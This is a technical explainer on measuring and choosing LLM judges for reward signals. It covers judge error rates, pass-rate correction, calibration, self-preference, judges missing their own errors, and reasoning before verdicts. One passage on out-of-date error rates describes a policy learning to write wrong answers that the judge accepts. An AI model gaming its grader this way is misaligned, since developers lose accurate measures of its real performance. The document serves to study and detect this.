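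The developer can group questions by how often the policy gets them right and compute J within each group. Narrower groups reduce the effect of question difficulty on J but leave fewer labels for computing it. A more direct check is to take questions the policy answered both rightly and wrongly, and count how often the judge scores a right answer above a wrong one to the same question. This requires several labelled answers per question, which conflicts with the advice to spread labels over many questions, so a developer may want a separate small sample for it.

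Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, present a method for making better use of a small number of labels. They estimate the policy's failure rate and the judge's two error rates together, and only allow error rates within an interval computed from the labelled answers. A version with separate error rates for different levels of judge confidence estimated the failure rate with up to about 30% lower mean squared error than the best alternative they tried. This improvement does not directly apply to estimates of J.

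Calibration also needs to be checked within each range of stated probabilities, usually with the expected calibration error (ECE). The developer sorts answers into bins by the judge's stated probability, takes the difference between the average probability and the share of right answers in each bin, and averages the differences. The judge that gave every pen answer a 60% chance has an ECE of zero but no discrimination, so researchers often add the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). That judge's Brier score is 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 it would get by always saying 50%.

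### Recovering accuracy from the pass rate

During training the judge scores thousands of answers, so the developer always knows the *pass rate*, the share of answers it accepts. As before, this share is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is the policy's true accuracy. Solving for p gives

p = (pass rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. For the judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, a pass rate of 0.42 gives a true accuracy of 0.12 / 0.60 = 0.20.

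Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the example of a judge with exactly these rates. The judge's raw pass rate overestimates the policy's accuracy when the true accuracy is below 75% and underestimates it when the true accuracy is above 75%. At a true accuracy of 95%, the judge would pass only 87% of answers.

Dividing by J magnifies any error in the measured rates. Suppose a developer has gold labels for 200 random answers, 40 right and 160 wrong, and uses them to estimate the TPR and FPR. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, the corrected accuracy of 0.20 has an error bar of 0.10. Counting the right answers among the same 200 gives an error bar of 0.055.

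According to Lee and colleagues' analysis, a judge with equal error rates on right and wrong answers needs a J above about 0.71 for the correction to beat a simple count, and even then the policy's accuracy must be close enough to 50%. They tested seven judges on human preferences from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' responses. None met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini met it.

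Prediction-powered inference makes better use of fresh labels by adjusting the simple count with the judge's verdicts. It gives the verdicts less weight when they track the gold labels poorly. In the example with 200 labels, it cuts the error bar from 0.055 to 0.048, which the simple count would need about 262 labels to match.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if the judge agrees with the gold labels no more often than the evaluated model is right, no unbiased method of this kind can cut the number of gold labels needed by more than half. This limit can easily apply when a strong policy grades itself. If the policy is right 90% of the time, it would have to judge more than 90% of its answers correctly for the limit not to apply.

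The pass-rate correction is therefore most useful between labelled samples, when a developer has a new pass rate but no new labels. It then relies entirely on the old error rates.

### When the error rates are out of date

Suppose that later in the run the pass rate has climbed from 0.42 to 0.80. With the original rates, the correction gives an accuracy of 0.50 / 0.60, or 0.83. But if the policy has learned to write answers that the judge accepts even when they are wrong, and the FPR has risen to 0.7, the true accuracy is 0.10 / 0.20, or 0.50. A pass rate of 0.80 would also fit an accuracy still at 0.20, with an FPR of 0.775. Distinguishing these cases requires fresh gold labels, however many answers the judge scores.

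A judge's error rates can differ this much between models even without training against the judge. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large judge two small models on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Mistral Large's J was 0.38 on the answers of Qwen 2.5 7B and only 0.09 on those of Gemma 3 12B. For a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, the values were 0.53 and 0.18, respectively.

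Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw pass rates from Mistral Large, the judge, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates increased the deficit to 33 points, with a 95% interval that started at 19. Prediction-powered inference, with separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at about 15 points. On mathematics, where the judge's J was more similar for the two models, the shared correction still turned a tie into a 9-point deficit for Gemma.

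This is why a judge's score on a fixed public benchmark can't replace a labelled sample. The benchmark measures the judge on other models' answers, and after a few hundred training steps the policy's answers may differ from those in exactly the ways that affect the judge's accuracy. The benchmark's mix of difficulty is also different, and its format often is too. Krumdick and colleagues found that, on questions GPT-4o could answer itself, it agreed with experts much more when it chose between a right and a wrong answer from two different models than when it graded a single answer. A policy's own attempts at a question are usually more alike than answers from two different models, so choosing between them is probably harder.

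Dorner and colleagues show that a judge agreeing with gold labels 85% of the time can still misstate a model's accuracy by up to 15 points in either direction, depending on whether its mistakes are mostly false acceptances or false rejections. Benchmarks are still a cheap way to discard bad judges before paying for labels.

### Early evidence that models can assess their own answers

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues carried out the first large study of self-evaluation in language models, using models of up to 52 billion parameters. They measured P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being true. On trivia, arithmetic, word problems and code, the largest model's P(True) was higher on average for right answers than for wrong ones, and answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were more often correct than the rest. Larger models were better at judging their own answers.

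P(True) was well calibrated when the prompt included examples of other answers with their correct verdicts, and less so without them. The examples improved calibration more than they improved the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The model also judged an answer better when it first saw several of its other attempts at the same question.

Besides the trouble that models had with their own answers, the study found that a model trained to predict whether it could answer a question at all was poorly calibrated on kinds of task outside its training data. Later work has looked more closely at both problems.

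### Judges do worst on questions they can't answer

Krumdick and colleagues built BFF-Bench, a set of 160 business and finance questions with answers by professionals, and added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered the questions, and five of them also judged the answers. The researchers then split each judge's verdicts by whether that judge had answered the question correctly.

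They measured agreement with the experts by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. The results for grading one answer at a time were:

| Judge | Questions it answered correctly, no reference | Questions it got wrong, no reference | Questions it got wrong, expert's answer supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
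| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

Without a reference answer, four of the five judges did far worse on questions they had got wrong than on those they had got right, and some were close to chance. The fifth, Yi, did poorly on both. The error bars are wide, up to about 0.14, but the pattern is consistent.

The judges' missing knowledge accounts for most of the gap. Some of it could come from the measure itself, since kappa tends to be low when one verdict dominates, and questions the judge can't answer are hard for other models too, so most answers to them are wrong. But kappa on these same questions rose to between 0.56 and 0.81 when the judges had an expert's answer to compare with. Answers by GPT-4o that experts had confirmed as correct worked nearly as well. References with deliberate mistakes made the judges worse.

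This is a serious problem for self-evaluation, because the policy's wrong answers come mostly from questions that are hard for it, and those are the answers the judge most needs to reject. The gap remained even though the judges in this experiment reasoned before each verdict and took a majority vote over five attempts. They also accepted wrong answers more often when the answers were their own, a form of self-preference.

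The judges are now several generations old. Current models can answer many more questions, so they should be reliable over a wider range. The drop may still appear at the edge of what they can answer, and a developer can check for it by computing J separately for questions the policy usually gets wrong.

### Calibrating a judge with a few labels

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, tested whether a small number of labels could turn a judge's probabilities into a good training reward. Their judge was a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model with an added component that outputs the probability that an answer is correct, without writing any text. They presented the options "correct" and "incorrect" in both orders and averaged the results, since models often favour an option because of its position.

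They then adjusted the probabilities with two numbers fitted to gold labels:

adjusted log-odds = 1.04 × raw log-odds − 0.56

This formula turns a raw probability of 70% into 58%. For the training runs, they fitted the two numbers on 1,024 labelled answers that other models had written to mathematics problems. In separate tests, about 100 labels gave most of the benefit.

The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, which they trained with a variant of GRPO on 5,584 mathematics problems. After 100 steps its accuracy on MATH-500 was:

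| Reward | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Same base model, probability read from the option letters | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The calibrated judge matched the answer key to within the error bar of about 1.6 points. The random reward produced almost no gain, which matters because some Qwen models improve under random rewards.

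The experiment doesn't show that better calibration led to better training. The method in the third row of the table is close to P(True), and its probabilities went through the same two-number adjustment. On the policy's own answers during training, its ECE was 0.141, against 0.074 for the calibrated judge, but the difference of 1.3 points between the two trained policies was within the noise. The adjustment raises or lowers all probabilities by the same rule, so it can't reorder answers. It can only change how strongly the update favours one answer over another. In 57% of groups, all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong, so even a better judge couldn't provide useful information there.

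Here the calibration did carry over from other models' answers to the policy's. It held for all 100 steps, and the average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy. But it failed on harder questions. In a second experiment, Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on the 1,758 problems that the untrained policy had solved in at most three of eight attempts. The judge gave answers to these problems an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were correct.

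On the hard problems, the judge's probabilities were wrong but still tended to rank right answers above wrong ones. With a cut-off at 0.5, it accepted 65% of the right answers and 9% to 10% of the wrong ones, for a J of about 0.55. A reward that combined its probabilities with partial credit for sound reasoning steps raised MATH-500 accuracy to 74.1% in 50 training steps, compared with 75.3% with a reward based on the answer key, a difference within the noise.

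The judge was also overconfident about code, which it had to assess without running. Of the programs it rated above 90%, only 74% were correct. Refitting the two numbers on 100 labelled programs cut the ECE from 0.142 to 0.090. The same fix might work for hard mathematics, but this is untested.

These results come from one subject, with a single run per reward. The judge was about 16 times the size of the policy, so the results may not hold for a policy that grades itself.

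### Learning to predict another model's scores

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, had a model assess its own answers to open-ended requests with no answer key. After each answer, the model predicted the scores from 0 to 9 that GPT-5.4 would give the answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Even before training, Qwen3-4B-Base predicted these scores better than chance.

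Their method, Self-Evaluation Elicitation, alternates two phases. In the first, reinforcement learning rewards the model for good answers, as scored by GPT-5.4, and for predicting those scores accurately. In the second, the model trains on GPT-5.4's actual scores, but the update targets only the part of the text that contains the predictions, not the answers. The researchers repeated the cycle 15 times with only 160 different examples.

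The average prediction error fell by 0.25 to 0.66 points on the ten-point scale, depending on the benchmark. On one test set, the model's agreement with GPT-5.4 rose from 0.63 to 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement, while a comparison method with about 5,000 examples reached 0.68. A Llama model improved similarly. The researchers conclude that the model could already largely evaluate itself and training only had to bring this ability out, which would explain why so few examples were enough.

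However, the target was GPT-5.4's scores, which were not checked by people or against an answer key. The paper calls agreement with these scores "calibration", but a model that agreed perfectly with GPT-5.4 would repeat its errors. The predictions also came closer to the scores of two other judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. This makes it less likely that the model had learned only GPT-5.4's quirks, but the three judges may share errors. To use such a model as a judge in training, a developer would still need to compare its scores with gold labels on the policy's own answers.

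The 160 examples don't show that 160 labels are enough to measure a judge, because they were used for training and each condition had only one training run. The model that scored them can also score as many answers as the developer likes.

### Frontier models

Recent results suggest that frontier models still make confident errors even when their accuracy is high. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 questions from four financial datasets, including professional exams. They altered each question in up to ten ways, such as rewording it, translating it or reordering the options, and measured how consistent the answers were.

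The models were right in 91% of cases, but 60% of their wrong answers had a consistency of at least 0.8, a common threshold for trusting an answer. In most of these cases, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version of the question.

Treating consistency as a judge that accepts any answer above the threshold makes these results comparable with the others. Its TPR is 0.93 and its FPR is 0.60, so its J is 0.32. Accepting only consistent answers would reduce the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%. Consistency therefore gives some information about whether an answer is correct, but it is limited, and asking more times would not help with questions on which the model always gives the same wrong answer. The two models also made the same confident mistakes about 3.5 times as often as they would have if their errors were unrelated, so using one to check the other would miss many of these mistakes.

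The test measured agreement between answers, and a model that reads and grades its own answer may do better or worse. The researchers advise labelling a small sample in a new subject and counting how many wrong answers the signal lets through before relying on it. This advice applies to both methods.

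## Testing whether a judge favours its own answers and misses its own errors

A model that grades its own work may rate its own answers above equally good answers from other models, which is called self-preference, or it may fail to notice its own mistakes. These two problems are easy to confuse. On the pen question, a judge with self-preference might choose its own explanation of why the answer is 19 over another model's equally good one. A judge that overlooks the discount accepts its own answer of 21, and would probably accept 21 from any other model too.

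### A separate test for each problem

To test for self-preference, a developer shows the judge pairs of equally good answers, one by the judge and one by another model, and counts how often it picks its own. As a baseline, the judge also compares equally good answers that it didn't write. The judge shows self-preference if it picks its own answers clearly more often than comparable answers by another model.

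To test for missed errors, the developer collects wrong answers to the same questions from the policy and several other models, hides who wrote them, and has the judge accept or reject each one separately. The judge does badly if its false-positive rate is higher on its own errors than on the other models' errors. With 100 wrong answers from each source, the error bar on the difference is about 0.13, so the test can detect only large differences. Repeating the comparison with right answers shows whether the judge is more lenient towards everything it writes or only towards its mistakes.

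In strict self-evaluation, missed errors usually do more damage than favouritism. Suppose a judge adds one point on a ten-point scale to everything the policy writes. All the answers in a GRPO group come from the policy, so subtracting the group's mean removes the bonus. The bonus also cancels in a DPO pair if both answers come from the policy. It matters if the training data include other models' answers, or if it lifts wrong answers over a fixed cut-off.

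It also matters whether the judge gives some of the policy's answers a larger bonus than others. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier evidence that judges give higher scores to text they find more predictable. A judge with this bias would favour the policy's most typical answers over its unusual ones, regardless of which are correct.

### Why a judge picks its own answer

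Early studies of self-preference counted how often a judge chose its own answer over another model's. But the judge's answer may be better, and even an unbiased strong model should choose its own answer over a weak model's nearly every time.

Later studies therefore looked at cases where an answer key or an outside judge had found the judge's own answer to be worse. Choosing that answer is a mistake, but judges may make it because they are unreliable on questions they can't answer, rather than because they favour their own answers.

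Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separate the two explanations by swapping one answer. Suppose the judge answered 21 to the pen question, another model answered 19, and the judge gives its own answer a 50% chance of being the better one. The researchers replace the judge's 21 with a wrong answer from a third model and ask again. If the judge gives that answer a 45% chance, only the remaining 5 points can be due to the judge having written the 21:

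self-preference = P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks another model's wrong answer)

Both probabilities come from comparisons with the same better answer. The researchers presented each pair in both orders. When several third models had failed the same question, they averaged over those models.

They applied this correction to the setups of four earlier studies, with nine datasets and 37,448 comparisons. On average, the correction removed 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. In about half of the experiments, the remaining self-preference was not statistically significant.

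Individual models differ widely from the average. In some experiments the judge was more likely to pick the other model's wrong answer than its own, which counts as a reduction of more than 100% and pulls the average up. The table gives some examples.

| Judge | Test | Probability of picking its own wrong answer | Self-preference after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | MATH-500 | 28.3% | −2.1 points |
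| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 35.5% | 0.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | MMLU | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU | 65.4% | 23.3 points |

MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. The two large effects are based on only 50 and 58 wrong answers, but both are statistically significant. For these judges, about a third of the original effect remained after the correction.

The method has two weaknesses. The third model's wrong answer could be worse than the judge's, although results were similar when the researchers used only third models that had given the same wrong answer. On open-ended tasks, other language models decided which answer was worse.

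For training, the uncorrected probability matters more than the corrected one. If a judge picks wrong answers 62% of the time, the update reinforces those answers whatever the reason. The corrected probability helps developers choose a remedy. Disguising who wrote an answer might reduce self-preference, but it can't help a judge that doesn't know the right answer. In that case, the developer needs to provide a reference answer or use a more capable judge.

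### Pairs of equal quality

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of unequal answers by comparing only answers of similar quality. Twenty models answered 100 everyday requests, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points.

Each of the 20 models then judged pairs that contained one of its own answers. It saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted a preference only if the model picked its own answer both times. For the baseline, the model compared equally good answers from two other models. The researchers chose one answer as the target in advance and counted how often the model picked it both times. The bias is the difference between these two rates.

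Of the 20 models, eight significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly favoured other models' answers, and three showed no significant bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own answer in only 19.3% of pairs, against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of 22.9 points against its own answers.

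Seven models failed a basic check, so their figures mean little. When two answers were at least 2.5 points apart, these models picked the better one less than 80% of the time. Four of the seven were close to guessing, including DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model. The prompt asked for a single-letter reply, which may have caused that result. Of the 13 models that passed, six favoured their own answers by more than 8 points, four favoured others' by more than 8, and three fell in between.

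Yang and colleagues intend the baseline to remove general preferences, such as one for long answers, but it can only partly do this. The target is chosen arbitrarily, so a preference for long answers helps the target about as often as it hurts it. If the judge itself writes long answers, that preference still shows up as self-preference. "Equal quality" also depends on the preferences of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose scores had a rank correlation of only 0.66. On pairs chosen to be difficult, human experts agreed with the classification of pairs as equal or unequal 79.8% of the time.

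To reduce the bias, the researchers had judges compare two answers on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, one criterion at a time. The answer that won on the most criteria won overall. This cut self-preference by an average of 31.5% in four models with a strong bias towards themselves. The reduction was 69.9% for LongCat-Flash-Chat but averaged less than 20% for the other three. The judges still recognised clearly better answers about as well as before. The researchers did not train a policy on the new verdicts, so the effect on training is unknown.

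### Using human scores as the reference

Spiliopoulou and colleagues allow answers to differ in quality and use human scores to adjust for the difference. Their statistical model can be written, in simplified form, as

judge's score = leniency + b × human score + self-bias + family bias

Leniency is how generous the judge is in general, and b is how closely its scores follow the human ones. The self-bias term applies only to the judge's own answers, and the family-bias term only to answers from related models, such as other models from the same company.

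Suppose b is 0.8, self-bias is 0.25 and leniency is zero. If people score two answers at 0.5 each, the judge gives 0.40 to another model's answer and 0.65 to its own. If the judge's own answer is worse and people score it at 0.2, the judge gives it 0.41. That is almost the same as the other model's 0.40, so without the human scores the judge would look unbiased.

The researchers applied the method to 5,364 answers from nine models, with three people scoring each answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers higher scores than their quality justified, while Llama 3 8B gave its own answers lower ones. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. The biases were small, around 0.02 on a scale where most scores fell between 0.9 and 1, but the scores of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed by about the same amount,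 so the bias could change their ranking. For the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the bias was larger for logical correctness, the quality closest to what a correctness reward is meant to measure.

The method uses human scores to adjust for quality, so any real difference in quality that those scores miss can appear as self-bias. All three raters gave the same score 81% of the time, but a statistic measuring their agreement was 0.28, where 1 is perfect. This statistic tends to be lower when most scores are high, as they were here. The main results were similar when scores from an outside family of models replaced the human ones.

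*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) is a newer benchmark of 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, with human preferences for each pair. The researchers measured how much more often a judge chose answers from itself or related models than human annotators and unrelated judges chose the same answers. In nine of the twelve combinations of judge and related model, the excess was between 5.2 and 11.0 points. The largest excess was for GPT-5 judging GPT-4's answers.

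Judges did not always favour their own answers or those of related models. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 10.0 points but disfavoured GPT-4's by 7.0, and Llama 3.3 70B slightly disfavoured its own. The average bias was 5.7 points for overall quality and 5.3 for how natural an answer sounded, but only 1.7 for safety. Because the bias varies by model and criterion, a developer has to measure self-preference for the actual judge and the quality it will reward.

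### Self, same-family and cross-family checking

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models as judges on nine benchmarks with known answers, from mathematics and logic puzzles to factual questions. The models judged their own solutions and those from models in the same family and in other families. For each combination, the researchers computed the false-positive rate and the generation-verification gap, which they call the *verifier gain*.

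Gains were smallest when models judged their own answers and largest when they judged answers from other model families. Models that were better at solving problems tended to accept more wrong answers from themselves and from models in the same family, but slightly fewer from other families.

Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, the strongest families in the comparison, gained almost nothing from judging their own answers. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models already check their work while they solve a problem, so a second check adds little. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families.

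Training may contribute to this pattern. When the researchers compared Qwen models before and after post-training, which included GRPO, the post-trained models accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained less from self-checking, although they were better at judging answers from other model families.

The researchers then measured how similar two models' solutions were by converting the text into vectors and comparing them. A judge accepted more wrong answers when its solutions were more similar to the solver's, both within and between model families. When judge and solver came from different families, the gain also fell as similarity rose.

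These results don't prove that judges are biased towards their own answers, because two other effects could contribute to the same pattern. A model that is right 95% of the time can gain at most 5 percentage points from any judge, so strong models can improve little by judging themselves but can help weaker models from other families more. Also, a judge's own wrong answers are to questions it failed to solve, while other models' wrong answers include many to questions it can solve. A judge would therefore tend to miss more of its own errors even if it treated all models' answers alike.

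### How much more often judges accept their own errors

A study of medical images comes closer to isolating the effect. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked six small image-reading models questions about scans and other medical pictures. They kept all 20,394 wrong answers and had every model judge each one. The judges weren't told which model had written an answer and couldn't see the conversation that had produced it.

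All six models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had written it themselves, after adjusting for some judges being more lenient, some models making more convincing mistakes, and some questions being harder for a particular judge. The *odds ratios* ranged from 2.32 for Lingshu-7B to 8.53 for MedGemma-1.5-4B, both specialised medical models.

Odds are the chance of accepting an answer divided by the chance of rejecting it. If a judge accepts half of other models' errors, its odds are 1. An odds ratio of 2.32 means that its odds for its own errors are 2.32, so it accepts 2.32/3.32 of them, or 70%. The effect in percentage points depends on the starting rate:

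| Acceptance of other models' errors | Acceptance of its own, odds ratio 2.32 | Acceptance of its own, odds ratio 8.53 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 79% |
| 50% | 70% | 90% |
| 70% | 84% | 95% |

These conversions apply to errors that the judge would otherwise accept at the rate in the first column. The average difference over many questions is smaller, because the judge would accept or reject some answers almost regardless of who wrote them. In a separate sample of 1,200 answers, half of them correct, the judges accepted their own wrong answers 17.6 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers. The gap ranged from 5.8 to 36.0 points across judges, and was 13.0 points for MedGemma, which had the highest odds ratio.

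Part of this is general leniency, because in the same sample the judges also accepted their own right answers 10.5 points more often than other models' right answers. But their false-positive rate was 17.6 points higher when they judged themselves, so J was 0.07 lower (interval 0.02 to 0.12). That is a substantial drop, because the average J of these models on their own answers in the main tests was only about 0.11. The pattern was not universal. Three of the six models were about as lenient towards their own right answers as towards their own wrong ones, or more so, relative to how they judged other models' answers.

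The judges may accept their own errors because they make the same mistake again. When the models answered 1,503 of these questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, only 8% of the new answers were right. About three quarters repeated the original error or were compatible with it.

A method called MirageCheck improved self-evaluation by asking the model a narrower question. The model first names a visual detail that would distinguish its answer from an alternative, then looks for that detail without seeing either answer, and finally decides which answer the detail supports. With this method, models still accepted 40% of their own wrong answers on average (the false-positive rate), down from 73%, and J rose from about 0.11 to 0.22.

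These figures are probably worse than a developer would see on most tasks, partly because the models had only about 4 to 8 billion parameters. In a smaller comparison, Jin and colleagues also found false-positive rates 22 to 34 points higher on medical images than on general ones. It is unclear how large the effect is for frontier models that judge text.

### Choosing between a copy and another model

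A developer can test several possible judges with the same gold labels for the policy's answers, because the labels don't depend on the judge. Suppose the policy is right 80% of the time. A copy of it accepts 95% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, while a model from another family accepts 85% of right answers and 35% of wrong ones. The copy's verdicts are more accurate overall, at 84% against 81%, but its J is only 0.35, against 0.50 for the other model. The other model is the better choice for training, at least if its errors don't all push the policy in the same direction.

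A copy is most likely to be good enough when an answer is easier to check than to produce. Lu and colleagues found larger gains on mathematics, sudoku and logic puzzles than on questions that required specialised or factual knowledge. The developer should still confirm that J is well above zero on the policy's own answers, including those to hard questions. Self-preference alone is not a reason to reject a copy that only compares the policy's answers with each other and gives them all about the same bonus.

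A judge from another model family is likely to be better than a copy of the policy when the policy is a strong reasoning model that already checks its own work, or when the copy accepts many more of the policy's errors than of other models' errors. It is also safer when the training data mix the policy's answers with those of other models. But a weak judge from another family can easily have a lower J than a copy, and on factual questions the judge needs to know the answer.

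A judge from a different model family can still make the same mistakes. When one of the five best judges in tests by Mikhailov and colleagues disagreed with the human preference, another of the five also disagreed 69% of the time, compared with an overall disagreement rate of 38%. Across all twelve judges, agreement was barely higher within families (kappa of 0.30) than between them (0.29). Some of the disagreements with the human preference may be matters of taste, since one person labelled each pair and the judges often picked a winner where that person saw a tie.

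A developer should choose a judge by how well it detects the policy's wrong answers, not by which company made it. Judges from different model families share some errors, which limits what a panel of them can add. During training, the policy may also learn errors that judges from other families accept.

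## Having the judge reason before it gives a verdict

The simplest way to improve a given judge may be to have it write out its reasoning before the verdict. This helps most when the judge can check an answer step by step, and least when it lacks a fact it needs. However, letting the judge read the policy's own reasoning can make it much worse at spotting wrong answers.

### What written reasoning can add

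A language model does a limited amount of computation for each word it writes, so a judge that has to reply at once with "correct" or "incorrect" must do all its checking before that word. If it reasons first, it can write down an intermediate result and build on it.

On the pen question, a judge that replies immediately might accept 21 because seven times 3 is 21. If it writes out the calculation first, it is more likely to notice the discount and reject the answer. Reasoning also lets a judge apply several criteria one at a time, such as accuracy and then completeness, instead of forming one overall impression.

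*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example in which a model judged the same two responses with and without extended reasoning. The question was how many times 7 divides 50!, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to 50. Seven of those numbers are multiples of 7, and 49 counts twice because it is 7 × 7, so the answer is 8. Response A was right, and response B missed the second factor of 7 in 49. Without extended reasoning, the judge chose B for its more detailed explanation. With extended reasoning, it worked out that 7 + 1 = 8, found B's mistake and chose A.

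Reasoning can't supply a fact that the model never learned. A judge that doesn't know when a treaty was signed may recall related events that narrow down the date, but it may also write only plausible guesses. The judges that Krumdick and colleagues tested all reasoned before giving their verdicts, but some were still close to chance on questions they had answered wrongly themselves.

### Reasoned labels in Constitutional AI

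*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test of reasoning in a judge. The researchers, at Anthropic, trained an assistant to be harmless, using a model instead of people to choose the less harmful of two responses. The labelling prompt contained a conversation, one of 16 written principles, and two responses marked (A) and (B), and it ended with "The answer is:". The researchers took the model's probabilities for (A) and (B) as the next words and rescaled them to sum to 1, so a label might be 70% for A. They then trained a preference model on these labels to score each response, and used the scores as the reward.

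In the version with reasoning, the prompt ended with an instruction to think step by step. The researchers read the probabilities after the model had written its reasoning. They also put several examples with hand-written reasoning at the start of the prompt.

To measure how accurate such judgements were, they used 438 comparisons in which they had chosen the better response themselves. Models could already get well over 90% of the 221 comparisons from earlier work right. The other 217 were new and harder, and mostly tested subtle kinds of harm. In some of these, the worse response was harmless but evasive.

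Reasoning significantly improved the accuracy of the larger models, which had up to 52 billion parameters. The trend suggested that even larger models would match preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. Sampling five chains of thought and averaging the resulting probabilities gave a small further gain.

However, reasoning made the labels too confident. A chain of thought usually ends by naming the better response, so the probability that follows it is close to 0% or 100%. Suppose a judge would favour A in six chains out of ten. A fair label for A would be about 60%, but a label from a single chain would be near 100% six times in ten and near 0% the other four times. Averaging over many chains would give a label of about 60%, but would take many times the compute.

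Bai and colleagues chose a simpler fix called *clamping*, which moves any label outside a fixed range to the nearest end of that range. A range of 20% to 80% helped slightly, but 40% to 60% helped more, so they used the narrower range, which changed a label of 99% to 60%. Without clamping, the assistant learned to give more extreme responses.

A preference model learns to separate two scores by the log-odds of the label. These are 4.6 for a label of 99% but only 0.4 for a label of 60%, so clamping a 99% label to 60% shrinks the gap to less than a tenth. Clamping also loses information, because an obvious case and a close one both end up at 60%. If the judge's verdicts were already all close to 0 or 1, clamping would do nothing for GRPO, because GRPO's normalising step cancels the change. Rewards of 0.6 and 0.4 produce the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0.

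The assistant trained on labels from a judge that reasoned first seemed slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than the one trained on labels given without reasoning. The judge that reasoned was also a different model, already trained to be helpful, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference.

### The same judge with reasoning on and off

Some recent models let the user switch extended reasoning on or off, which allows a cleaner comparison. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested three small Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. They used the same prompt in both modes and gave each judge every pair in both orders.

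A judge that picks the better response with probability *a* picks the worse one with probability 1 − *a*, so its J on these pairs is 2*a* − 1. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the results were:

| Category | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | J without | J with | Computation with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.1% | 96.1% | 0.90 | 0.92 | 1.47 times |
| Hard chat | 60.1% | 78.8% | 0.20 | 0.58 | 1.87 times |
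| Safety | 84.2% | 87.7% | 0.68 | 0.75 | 1.50 times |
| Mathematics and code | 77.1% | 96.1% | 0.54 | 0.92 | 2.45 times |

Reasoning made little difference on ordinary chat, where the judge was already nearly always right, but a large difference on mathematics, code and hard chat. Hard chat contains subtle comparisons and responses that look better than they are.

Reasoning added an average of 10.5 points across the four categories, more than other ways of improving the judge. Seven worked examples in the prompt added an average of 4.5 points and took about eight times as much computation as the plain prompt, because the judge had to read them each time. A reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet added about 6 points and took around 1.4 times as much computation as the plain prompt.

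Safety was an exception, because a written rubric that defined a correct refusal and listed common failures helped more than reasoning did. The 4-billion-parameter judge reached 95.3% accuracy with the rubric and no reasoning, compared with 87.7% with reasoning and no rubric. For the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, the rubric raised accuracy from 71.6% to 84.5%, while reasoning alone barely changed it (71.7%). Safety verdicts depend on a policy that someone has to decide, which a judge can't work out by reasoning longer.

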